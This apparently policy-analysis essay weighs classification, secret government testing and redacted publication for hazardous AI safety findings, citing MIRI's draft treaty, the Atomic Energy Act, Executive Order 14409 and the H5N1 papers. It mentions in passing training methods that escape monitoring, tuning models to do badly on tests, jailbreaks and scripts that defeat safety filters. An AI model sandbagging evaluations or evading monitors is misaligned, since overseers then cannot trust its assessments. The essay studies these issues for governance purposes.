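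The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at all cognitive tasks. Its staff have drafted a treaty to do this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limited both the size of training runs and research into better methods. Scher and colleagues think limits on computing power would fail on their own, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by about two-thirds a year. After four years at that rate, reaching the same level would take only about an eightieth of the computation.

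The draft restricts four kinds of research: better or cheaper training methods for general-purpose systems, training methods that escape monitoring, better manufacturing of AI chips, and better chip designs. A new international body would sort restricted work into "controlled" research, which it would monitor, and "prohibited" research, which nobody could fund, teach or publish. Every country would also need a secure way for people to report restricted discoveries they made by accident. Scher and colleagues cite the born secret doctrine as a precedent for these rules.

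The draft ban might cover an elicitation method, because the commentary on it says the ban must reach research that increases what AI systems can do, including improvements in how people run finished models. The method that raised the hypothetical laboratory's result from 10 successes in 100 to 31 arguably did that. The ban would not cover the rest of the finding, and it would allow research on a specific application that doesn't advance general ability.

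Mark and Scher come closer to a case for classifying safety findings. They would let agencies classify AI research done outside government and punish its publication like other disclosures of classified information, partly to keep research methods from malicious actors. Classifying a finding about weapons would fit that purpose. But their main comparison is between algorithmic advances and nuclear science, so they too are thinking mainly of capability work. Aaron Scher is an author of all the institute's works discussed here, and the case for classifying AI research rests on a fairly small group of writers. Anyone who wants to classify safety findings has to adapt arguments that these writers made mainly about capability research.

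### The Act may already cover some findings

For nuclear weapons, Congress may not need to pass anything. Zhang and Henderson, who work on AI and law at Princeton University, argue that the existing Act could apply to AI models. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The Act covers information about nuclear weapon design whoever produces it and however they arrived at it. *The Progressive* suggests that a new combination of public facts can qualify.
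2. If a model gives a user instructions for building a nuclear weapon, the answer may therefore be Restricted Data, and supplying it may be an illegal communication.
3. Where the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can filter what it produces. If the filter works, only the blocked answers would be secret, and the model itself would not be.
4. Once a developer publishes the weights, effective filtering is extremely difficult. If people can retrieve the nuclear information from the weights, then the weights, or the part of them that holds the information, may have been born secret when training put it there.
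5. The developer may have had the necessary "reason to believe" that the information would be used to cause injury. A court could infer this from the danger itself, as Judge Warren seems to have done, and developers have supplied further evidence by warning about nuclear risks in public. Anthropic did so in October 2024.

If this is right, the Attorney General could ask a court to block a model's release. The Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, could also subpoena a developer in order to examine its model's outputs.

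Zhang and Henderson think a model could conceivably reach this point. They cite John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. They write that the government classified his work. A model with the abilities of a good physics student might design such a weapon for anyone who asked.

The last steps of the argument are weaker. A court would probably struggle to identify the part of a model's weights that holds a secret, since researchers can say little about what most of the weights do. The statute also requires reason to believe that the data *will* be used to injure the country, and a company's general warning that such risks are approaching is much weaker evidence than an article about a hydrogen bomb. The department's rules also require a written decision from the secretary or deputy secretary before private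 information becomes Restricted Data, so the government would probably contact a developer before prosecuting it.

The early steps are more convincing. They imply that if safety testers at a private laboratory got a model to explain how to build a nuclear weapon, the transcript might already be secret. Having it would not be a crime without an intent to do harm, but publishing it could be. So the born secret doctrine may already cover a small class of hazardous AI findings. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds, partly because smaller developers lack the large companies' informal contacts with officials. They also doubt that restricting information is the right approach if ordinary people can use models to reconstruct nuclear secrets.

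### The constitutional objection

A new secrecy law covering anything other than nuclear weapons would have to survive the First Amendment. Mark and Scher favour classification as policy, so their pessimism about its chances in court carries some weight. They distinguish classic prior restraints, which flatly prohibit publishing, from administrative ones, which are licensing systems. A scheme for classifying research would be a classic prior restraint. Courts tolerate licensing more readily if it has clear standards, quick decisions and access to judges, and if the government has to justify each refusal.

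The test for a classic prior restraint comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government failed to stop the *New York Times* from publishing a history of the Vietnam War. The government must show that publication "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The documents were already classified when the newspaper got them, but the government still had to go to court to try to block publication. Classifying an AI finding would similarly do little by itself to stop a laboratory that was determined to publish.

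Mark and Scher think the government did comparatively well in *The Progressive* because everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. In September 2025 they had no comparable demonstration for AI. Evidence about what models can do has improved since then, as the exploit tests in the previous section show. But a court would ask what publishing this paper would cause. The invented finding concerns one difficult step towards a dangerous substance, and an attacker would still have to complete the others. The danger is serious, but it's hard to call the damage direct or immediate, let alone certain. A complete and tested recipe for a pandemic virus might meet the standard, but few safety papers contain anything like that.

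The government could instead wait for publication and then prosecute. This avoids the rule against prior restraint, but the secret is already public by then, and a trial may force prosecutors to reveal more of it. Mark and Scher report that agencies often deal with leaks through internal discipline for this reason. When prosecutors bring charges over nuclear secrets, they often use the Espionage Act instead.

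Mark and Scher suggest that restrictions on software have a better chance in court. In the dispute over Bernstein's encryption program, they read the appeals court as having separated source code, which programmers write and discuss, from object code, which only instructs a machine. Later courts have upheld controls on software because of what it does. One allowed a prosecution for exporting a program that simulates nuclear reactions, and others upheld restrictions on files for making untraceable guns. The same reasoning could cover the part of a hazardous finding that looks like a tool, such as a script that automatically defeats a safety filter. A paragraph describing how the filter fails looks like academic speech, which the First Amendment protects about as strongly as any. But a competent reader could often write the script from the paragraph, so restricting only the script would be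 less effective.

Another possible legal basis is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court upheld a law that prevented a charity from training designated terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher use the case to defend limits on releasing models that could help people make biological weapons. The case fits research papers less well, because the charity was dealing with particular groups that the government had named, while a scientific paper is addressed to everyone, and most of its readers are harmless.

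A president probably could not create such a scheme without Congress, even if the First Amendment allowed it. Under the major questions doctrine, US agencies need clear authority from Congress for decisions of great importance, and Mark and Scher find no existing law that would let an agency classify private AI research.

### Can a law define a hazardous AI finding?

Nuclear weapons are a fairly well-bounded subject. They need particular materials, few people work on them, and a physicist generally knows when a calculation is about a bomb. Hazardous AI findings have no common subject. One may concern viruses, another banking software, and a third the wording of a request to a chatbot. They share a possible harmful effect on the world, which often nobody can judge until the experiment is over. In the invented laboratory, the pilot and the main trial used the same task and model, but the pilot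 produced a dull result and the main trial a dangerous one.

A clear definition matters most for the born secret feature, because people can obey a rule that makes information secret from the moment it is created only if they can recognise that information. A vague category backed by prison sentences would deter careful researchers, who read the rules, more than reckless ones.

Defenders can reply that the nuclear category had no clear boundary either. Congress failed to draw one in 1946, and officials have been working it out ever since. The department's rules list subjects presumed secret, such as detailed weapon designs, and others presumed open, such as basic science and civilian power reactors. Scher and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the unresolved legal status of born secrets, and would give their international body the power to answer researchers' questions and revise the categories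 as the technology changed.

The reply is fair, but a list that officials keep revising works only if people can find out what is on it and nobody goes to prison for misjudging a borderline case. The most defensible AI law would therefore drop the born secret rule and keep the power that the Secretary of Energy used for SILEX. It would name a few narrow subjects, such as tested methods for getting help with mass-casualty weapons. A senior official could classify a private finding on one of these subjects in writing, with public notice that a decision had been made. The law could also require laboratories to report such findings and withhold them from publication for a fixed period while officials decide, as government contractors already do.

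Keeping the list current would still be a problem. Mark and Scher calculate that just getting approval to collect information from companies can take 208 days, and that White House review of an important rule can take 90 days at each of two stages. They want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this process. Some rules might already be exempt from public comment because they concern military functions.

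A difference that is harder to dismiss is that nuclear secrecy has always been helped by the scarcity of plutonium and enriched uranium. Someone who learns how a bomb works still can't easily build one. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models needed fewer than eight high-end AI chips to develop, which is too little computing for anyone to detect reliably. Supporters of secrecy can say that information needs more protection when scarce materials don't provide a second barrier. Opponents can answer that scarce materials did more than secrecy to keep nuclear weapons from spreading.

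### What would happen to the five parts

Under a strict born-secret law, all five parts of the invented finding would be secret as soon as the laboratory's staff wrote them down, and each would stay secret until officials released it. A law modelled on the Department of Energy's current rules would probably treat the parts differently.

The bare fact of a finding has the best chance of release. Under the nuclear rules, officials presume that the fact, time and place of a weapons test are open. By analogy, the laboratory could announce that a commercial model helps untrained people with a dangerous task, perhaps without naming the model or the task. Officials also presume that a test's explosive yield is open if they give it as a range, such as 20 to 150 kilotons. The laboratory might therefore be allowed to write that the model "at least doubled" the success rate, but not to give the exact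 figures of 31 and 8.

The test materials would stay secret, like details of the critical steps in making nuclear material. The elicitation method would also stay secret, probably for years. Other laboratories could learn it only if their staff had clearances, which would exclude most academics and nearly all foreign researchers.

The faulty filter resembles the vulnerabilities of American weapons to sabotage, which the rules also presume secret. Secrecy about the filter has an obvious end date, the day the company repairs it. But the company's engineers would have to know about the fault to repair it, so they would need clearances too, or an exception in the law. The hundred volunteers who learned the improved method would have gone home knowing a state secret without having clearances. Under a law worded like the Atomic Energy Act, explaining the method to a friend could be a crime if they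 had reason to believe that the friend would misuse it.

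## The case for secret testing with results shared only with those who can act

A government can keep dangerous results away from attackers without making research illegal. Its own testers examine models in secret and share the findings only with people who can act on them, such as the developer, a software maintainer or the operator of a power grid. Since June 2026 the United States has been building a system like this, mainly for models that are good at hacking.

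### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, gave three agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process that tests how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies were the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. The order gives no figure for the threshold, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that it is classified too. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company might never learn how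 its own model scored.

The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA and Pentagon officials. The wording seems to refer to the choice of threshold, but commentators generally take it to include the decision on each model. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, from the Federation of American Scientists, points out that on this reading one official both sets the standard and applies it.

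Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would be covered. If so, it can give officials access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". Press accounts often wrongly count the 30 days back from public release. If partners were due to receive a model on 1 October, officials could have it from 1 September, and the public might not get it until November. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that offered a week would still be within the order's terms.

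An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, but Lawfare reports that the White House pulled it hours before a planned signing. Some industry officials had called 90 days too onerous, Michelle Nie writes in the Center for a New American Security's annotated copy of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, reportedly persuaded the president to drop the draft by warning that regulation would slow the race with China. Testing was voluntary under that draft too, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026).

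Developers and officials choose the trusted partners together. The stated aim is to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but the order gives no criteria for choosing partners. Partners receive the model itself, which they can use to look for weaknesses in their own systems, but not necessarily the government's test results. Vivek Chilukuri, also at CNAS, thinks the term "trusted partners" is vague enough to include allied governments, but notes that Canada, Australia and New Zealand got access to Anthropic's Mythos only in the week of the order.

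The last component is a Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws. It coordinates the search for flaws, checks that they are real, and decides which need fixing first. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle and said it was already taking in vulnerabilities. Participation is voluntary here too. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as coordinating repairs but not ordering companies to make them, and reports that the administration had not named the agency that would run it day to day.

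### Whether the review is really voluntary

The order calls its framework voluntary, and section 3(c) provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new AI models. The White House said on social media that overseeing models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", according to the law firm King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*.

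However, section 3(c) limits only section 3, and the government has other powers. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign persons from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Officials had learned that users could get past the models' safeguards. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees and that the company responded by disabling both models for all customers. Commerce eased the controls in stages later that month. On 26 June OpenAI restricted the release of a new model at the administration's request, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

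After the events of June, a company may not feel free to refuse. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, which fairly describes the pressure on companies but not the order's text. Developers also can't opt out of being assessed. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label."

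### The unpublished framework

The White House said the framework was complete by the 1 August deadline. Three days later it briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that those present agreed to the arrangement. Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft before the briefing, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the firms had not yet seen the details. Both reports could be true if the final version differed from the draft.

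The administration does not plan to publish the framework, although the order does not make it classified. An official told Axios that the framework being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that companies outside the process remained uninformed and that nobody could tell which trusted partners would qualify. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in mid-October, when Conner wrote. By then federal agencies also faced a lawsuit over it, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

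What outsiders know comes mostly from people at the meetings, whom Axios' *Scoop* (2026) interviewed:

- A covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework clearly defines neither "state of the art" nor "national security risk".
- Open models are excluded, and nothing in the framework restricts them after release.
- During the review, the models sit in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses them.
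- Officials from several agencies take part in the review.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. This makes the test a better guide to what customers will get, but it leaves less time to change the model before release.

It is unclear how much testing has happened under these rules. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, spoke in late August of many conversations with developers. He did not name the companies or say whether any had handed over an unreleased model. In October the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, infrastructure operators and civil society groups, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026).

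### Why the tests might need to be secret

Government testers have information that outsiders don't, such as the NSA's knowledge of foreign hackers' methods and targets and of weaknesses in the networks it defends. A test built from this information would measure the danger better than one built from public puzzles, but publishing the test would reveal the information. Defense One cites reporting that the NSA already uses Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well Mythos finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Those governments would learn what to repair from a published report on the second exercise.

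A public threshold could also help attackers. If officials announced that they review every model that can break into a certain kind of system unaided, criminals could learn from each new designation which product is worth jailbreaking. Developers might also stop just short of the threshold, or tune a model to do badly on the tests. This is a good argument for keeping the test tasks secret but a weaker one for keeping the results secret. James Sanders, another CNAS researcher, calls the classified process "unusual", because evaluators often keep questions secret but routinely publish methods and results, including on cyber risks. CAISI and UK AISI did so for Kimi K3 without apparent harm. Sanders adds that secrecy gives officials more leeway over which models to cover, and so requires much more trust in how they use that leeway.

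The administration's main argument is that defenders need time to patch. Advanced models find software flaws faster than people can fix them, and attackers and defenders can use the same model. The White House said Gold Eagle would help defenders advance "faster than adversaries", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth spoke of a "wartime footing" for patching. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), likewise urges every user of business software to harden its defences, ideally within a few months, and supports a government clearinghouse.

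The value of a month's head start depends on how quickly people install the fixes. Suppose a new model finds 600 serious flaws, and the software's maintainers can fix 20 a day. If attackers get the model on the same day as defenders, each flaw stays open for 15 days on average, or 9,000 flaw-days in all. If defenders get it 30 days earlier, and everyone installs each fix at once, the total falls to zero. But if hospitals take another 60 days to install each fix, attackers have 45,000 flaw-days without the head start and 27,000 with it, a reduction of only 40 per cent. Secrecy therefore removes a smaller share of the exposure when defenders have too few staff to install fixes quickly.

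Chilukuri makes the same point about real institutions, arguing that many rural hospitals and local utilities have barely caught up with the security practices of a decade ago and that early access to a powerful model won't change that. CISA has also lost about a third of its workforce since 2025, according to Nie. Experts quoted in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the promises about Gold Eagle were overblown, but expected it to help organisations decide what to patch first.

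A Semafor commentary defends secrecy while conceding that nobody would accept secret tests for medicines or cars, and that secrecy does not inspire confidence in the government's ability to keep people safe. It argues that the government doesn't yet have a real safety test to hide, because researchers still don't know exactly how language models work and private companies know more about AI safety than officials do. On this view, the review exists to give the government a head start, which could be valuable for defence and attack and which any government would want to keep private.

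If the purpose of the review is a head start, passing it does not mean that a model is safe, and the public should not treat it as a certificate. Some of the officials who can act on a flaw may also prefer to keep it for their own hacking, and the order contains no rule on which flaws the NSA must send for repair.

### The nuclear example

The best evidence for secret testing comes from nuclear weapons, where the relevant knowledge is already secret. The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (October 2024) divided the testing of AI models between civilian and security agencies. It put the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, in charge of voluntary unclassified tests. The NSA was to develop classified tests of hacking ability within 120 days, and the Department of Energy was to do the same for nuclear and radiological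 risks through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

The memorandum called for test facilities that could handle Restricted Data. The department had to complete its first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model, testing it both largely as supplied and, where appropriate, after extra training that might make it more dangerous. It also had to report to the president at least once a year and recommend any corrective action. Agencies were to send their test results to the AI Safety Institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. The 2024 plan gave this civilian body a central role, while the 2026 order gives NIST, CAISI's parent, only a consulting role. Daniel Remler of CNAS calls it a "mystery" that CAISI is not at least a co-leader.

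The NNSA had begun working with Anthropic before the memorandum appeared. From April 2024, government specialists tested Claude in a classified computing environment, where they could ask questions that were themselves secret. An uncleared company can't run such a test properly because its staff may not know which details of a weapon design matter and might not recognise a dangerous answer from the model.

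The NNSA then helped Anthropic build a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts nuclear-related conversations into worrying and harmless ones. The agency supplied a list of warning signs that distinguish a would-be bomb maker's questions from those of a physics student or a patient having radiation treatment, and did not need to share any weapon designs. The list drew on secret knowledge and was sensitive, but it was not classified, so engineers without clearances could use it. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier was right 96 per cent of the time in preliminary tests and was already running on conversations with Claude.

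The 96 per cent figure can mislead because dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose that one nuclear-related conversation in 10,000 is worrying, and that the classifier catches 96 per cent of those but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. In a million such conversations, it would catch 96 of the 100 worrying ones and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about one flag in a hundred would be real, so people or other systems would have to check the flagged conversations. Preliminary tests can't easily show how often false alarms will occur in ordinary use.

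The classifier also protects only the products that use it. Anthropic said it would share the approach with other companies, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifier. Outsiders can't check whether the warning signs are the right ones. The method also may not transfer well to other fields. The government has a near monopoly on detailed knowledge of nuclear weapons, but much of the expertise in hacking and biology is in companies and universities, and a secret process would largely shut out their researchers.

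### Models and dangers that the order misses

Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber capability. A model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at helping amateurs grow viruses would not be a covered frontier model, at least on the order's text. In the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, compiled by Rosen and O'Brien, Theo Bearman wants the designation to take account of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers and of models' ability to speed up AI research.

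Supporters can reply that the order starts where the evidence is strongest, and that other channels deal with the rest. CAISI's agreements with developers support tests on biology, and the NNSA's work covers nuclear weapons. *Under the Radar*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank friendly to the administration, proposes similar benchmarks for biological weapons and other dangers once those capabilities are advanced enough. Waiting is reasonable if officials can tell when that point has arrived, but they would already need to be testing for those dangers to know.

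The exclusion of open models is harder to defend on safety grounds, since nobody can withdraw such a model after release. The framework would not cover an American company that planned to publish the weights of a strong hacking model, though a month of patching beforehand would be especially useful in that case. But the administration also wants to promote American open models. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, wants them to become a leading choice around the world. A pre-release review of Chinese open models was never likely, and CAISI tests those after release.

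Models that companies keep for themselves are another gap, and some of the sharpest criticism of it comes from the administration's allies. The America First Policy Institute estimates that in early 2026 the best models inside AI companies were about two months ahead of the best public ones. The 30 days of access apply only to models that a company plans to release, so thousands of employees may use a dangerous model, or a spy may steal it, before any official hears of it. Sanders worries that the order could encourage companies to keep more models internal.

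The institute offers three remedies. Officials could read the existing framework broadly, because it already lets developers ask about models "under development". The president could require leading companies to submit any model that matches or exceeds their best on the classified tests. Or companies could report regularly, perhaps monthly, on what their internal models can do. Regular reporting would burden companies least, and officials would still learn when to worry. Compulsory submission would close the gap most completely, but it would be hard to reconcile with the assurance in section 3(c), and the president would need another source of legal authority for it.

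Companies can also decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns of gaps if major developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. It also notes that gathering sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems gives attackers a new target. Defenders of the voluntary approach can point out that the largest American developers came to the August meeting and agreed. Caleb Withers of CNAS observes that developers are mindful of how the government can reward or punish them, especially after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. So participation may be high, but it depends on the companies' goodwill and on pressure that no statute defines. Chilukuri thinks an arrangement that leaves national security to the judgment of a few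 companies can work for a time but is ultimately "untenable".

Bearman also doubts that 30 days is long enough, since outside evaluators have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the short periods companies allow them. A longer window would help the testers and the people patching software, but it would also delay a product in a market where the leader can be only a few months ahead of its rivals. Because the scheme is voluntary, the window can't be much longer than companies will tolerate.

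### How this position treats the five parts

The hypothetical laboratory's finding would fall outside Executive Order 14409 because it concerns a dangerous substance, not hacking, and the model is already on sale. Officials would learn of the finding only if the laboratory chose to report it, since this position doesn't require private researchers to do so. But a government that took the position seriously could run the same test itself or set up a secure channel for reports, and would then handle the five parts separately.

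The faulty filter is the easiest case for sharing results only with those who can act, because the company can remove the danger by itself. It needs to know about the fault immediately, in enough detail to repair it, and nobody else needs to know until the repair is finished.

The test materials would stay in a government facility, where cleared testers could run them on other models. As with the NNSA's work, developers would receive something derived from the materials, such as a list of warning signs for their classifiers, rather than the marking scheme.

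Officials would give the elicitation method to the company whose model they tested. Other companies should have it too, because their models probably have the same weakness, and so should allied institutes that would otherwise repeat the disappointing pilot. Each new recipient makes a leak more likely. If ten recipients each independently had a 5 per cent chance of leaking the method, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40 per cent. Officials would therefore have to choose between leaving some developers exposed and accepting a considerable risk of a leak.

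The size of the effect would go to the developer and to the officials who decide how urgent the problem is. They need the figures of 31 and 8 to judge from a second trial whether the company's repair has brought the success rate back down towards the search engine's level.

The finding that a model can help untrained people with a dangerous task is the most awkward case for this position, because so many people could act on it even without the details. Officials would probably tell the developer and the agencies that prepare for attacks, and might tell the public after the repair. Meanwhile, a school buying the product, a legislator drafting a safety law and a rival laboratory deciding what to study would not know about the danger.

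## The case for publishing findings after expert review, with the dangerous detail removed

If a finding were published with the dangerous details removed, schools, legislators and rival laboratories could learn of the danger without learning how to cause it. Biologists debated this approach long before AI researchers did. In December 2011, a US advisory board recommended it for two papers on bird flu, but changed its mind a little over three months later.

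### Two bird flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. It did not spread easily from person to person, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to do so. Two teams tried to find out, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin. Fouchier's team altered H5N1 itself, while Kawaoka's put an altered H5N1 gene into the virus that caused the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Both teams made viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the research (Collins, 2012, *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*).

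Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. According to Tiki-Toki's online timeline *H5N1*, Fouchier also described his result at a conference in mid-September 2011, and the popular science press reported it within two weeks. NIH asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert committee that advises the US government, to review both manuscripts only after that, so the basic result was public before any reviewer had considered whether it should be.

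NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that the experiments confirmed H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, which health officials needed to know. But the specific findings would also let other people make such a strain, so the board advised publishing the papers without certain details. The government announced this advice on 20 December 2011 in a press statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). The journals and authors were free to ignore the advice.

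### Nobody could lawfully share the missing detail

Some people needed the details that the board wanted to remove. Health officials in countries where H5N1 circulated among poultry might use a list of the mutations to spot a dangerous strain early. But no system existed for deciding who qualified to receive the list and sending it to them.

Setting up a system to share the withheld details raised many legal questions, probably including export control. American export rules generally don't cover research that scientists have published or intend to publish, but details that authors agree to hold back may lose this exemption, and sending them to a colleague abroad may then require a licence. The U.S. Government's 2024 implementation guidance still warns that restricting publication may have consequences under export law. Redaction could thus make it harder to share the details with the people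 who were supposed to have them.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought Fouchier and Kawaoka together with other specialists, mostly in influenza. The two presented unpublished data and clarified what their viruses could do. The participants preferred publishing the full papers after a delay to publishing shortened versions quickly. Fouchier and Kawaoka then revised their manuscripts.

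### The board changes its mind

The board met again in closed session on 29 and 30 March and received a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper once he had made some scientific clarifications.

Most members thought the mutations described in Fouchier's manuscript did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the paper would not enable misuse in the near term. The minority thought his altered viruses did spread this way and seemed as dangerous as the H5N1 they came from.

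They also disagreed about the benefits. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka told *Nature*'s reporters that the researchers had been able to explain how few mutations separated circulating viruses from one that could spread between ferrets. That small number is alarming, but also a reason to tell the people who monitor poultry what to look for. The minority replied that viruses in nature might evolve differently, that existing surveillance could not catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread, and that watching for the laboratory mutations might distract from more important ones.

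Members of the majority also worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding useful health information and would cooperate less, a concern that had little to do with how dangerous the papers were. They thought some future findings would be too dangerous to publish, and urged the government to build a secure way of sharing them quickly.

The Dutch government separately held that sending Fouchier's manuscript to an American journal was an export of sensitive technology, which needed a licence under European Union rules. Fouchier argued that the rules exempted basic research but applied anyway, and the government granted the licence in April 2012. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both in full. A Dutch court later upheld the licence requirement, but an appeal court set that judgment aside without settling whether a licence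 was required.

Supporters can fairly say that the bird flu case never tested redaction, because nobody published a redacted paper. But governments could not set up controlled sharing in the few months after the research was finished and the press had reported it.

### What American rules have asked for since

The board also concluded that officials should deal with such problems early in a project, well before a manuscript is ready. The government had announced a policy based on this principle the day before the reversal. The policy required federal agencies to review research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, according to *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

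Twelve years later, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) combined this policy with two later ones. It divided the duties among three parties:

- Researchers had to flag risky work, communicate the results responsibly and follow an approved plan for limiting the risks.
- Each institution needed a review committee of at least five members, which would draft that plan with the researcher. The plan covered how to communicate the results as well as how to conduct the experiments.
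- The funding agency had to approve the plan before the risky experiments could start. Institutions and researchers that broke the rules could lose federal money.

The implementation guidance gave the committees several options. Researchers could publish everything, with or without an explanation of its benefits and the precautions taken, publish most of it and let approved people apply for the rest, send it only to selected people, or release nothing. They could also delay publication until an agreed event made the information less dangerous. If the plan didn't reduce the risk enough, the agency could ask for "voluntary redaction" or withhold funding, so researchers who relied on the grant may have felt pressure to redact.

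The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), focused on experiments that make pathogens more dangerous and contained no rule about publishing papers. It suspended federal funding for those experiments, called for public reporting of such work, and set a penalty for violators of up to five years without federal life-science grants.

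The U.S. Government's replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out in late July 2026, almost eleven months late. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which enhances a biological agent in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. The ban covers creating mirror organisms, which are microbes built from mirror-image molecules. Scientists publicised their dangers in 2024, before anyone could make one. A single government review body examines borderline proposals and should normally finish within 90 days.

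Only one short paragraph deals directly with publication. If a journal asks authors to identify covered research in their cover letters, the authors must describe their precautions, any conditions on information that came with the funding, and their institution's review. Journals "should consider" creating review procedures, and editors "could consider" reviewing such manuscripts more strictly than usual. Institutions must also avoid releasing information that compromises national security.

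The funding conditions give the state power over what researchers share. A researcher's plan for limiting risk can include controls on sharing information and a promise to tell journal publishers about the work before submitting a manuscript. An institution that breaks the terms can lose its current federal funding and up to five years of eligibility. The policy also counts an "information hazard" as a possible harm to society, so an experiment might fall under the ban partly because of what people would learn from its results.

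Under this approach, authors, institutions and journals decide what to print. This fits NSDD-189, a 1985 presidential directive under which the government should restrict federally funded basic research only by classifying it. The 2026 policy is mostly meant to stop dangerous experiments before they produce anything to publish, which makes less sense for AI safety tests. The commercial model in the invented example was dangerous before the laboratory tested it, and cancelling the test would have left it on sale.

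The details were still unsettled in late 2026. Agencies had until mid-November to issue guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. Under NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, work that might be dangerous gain-of-function research stays paused until NIH sets its own requirements. Even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear that the vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

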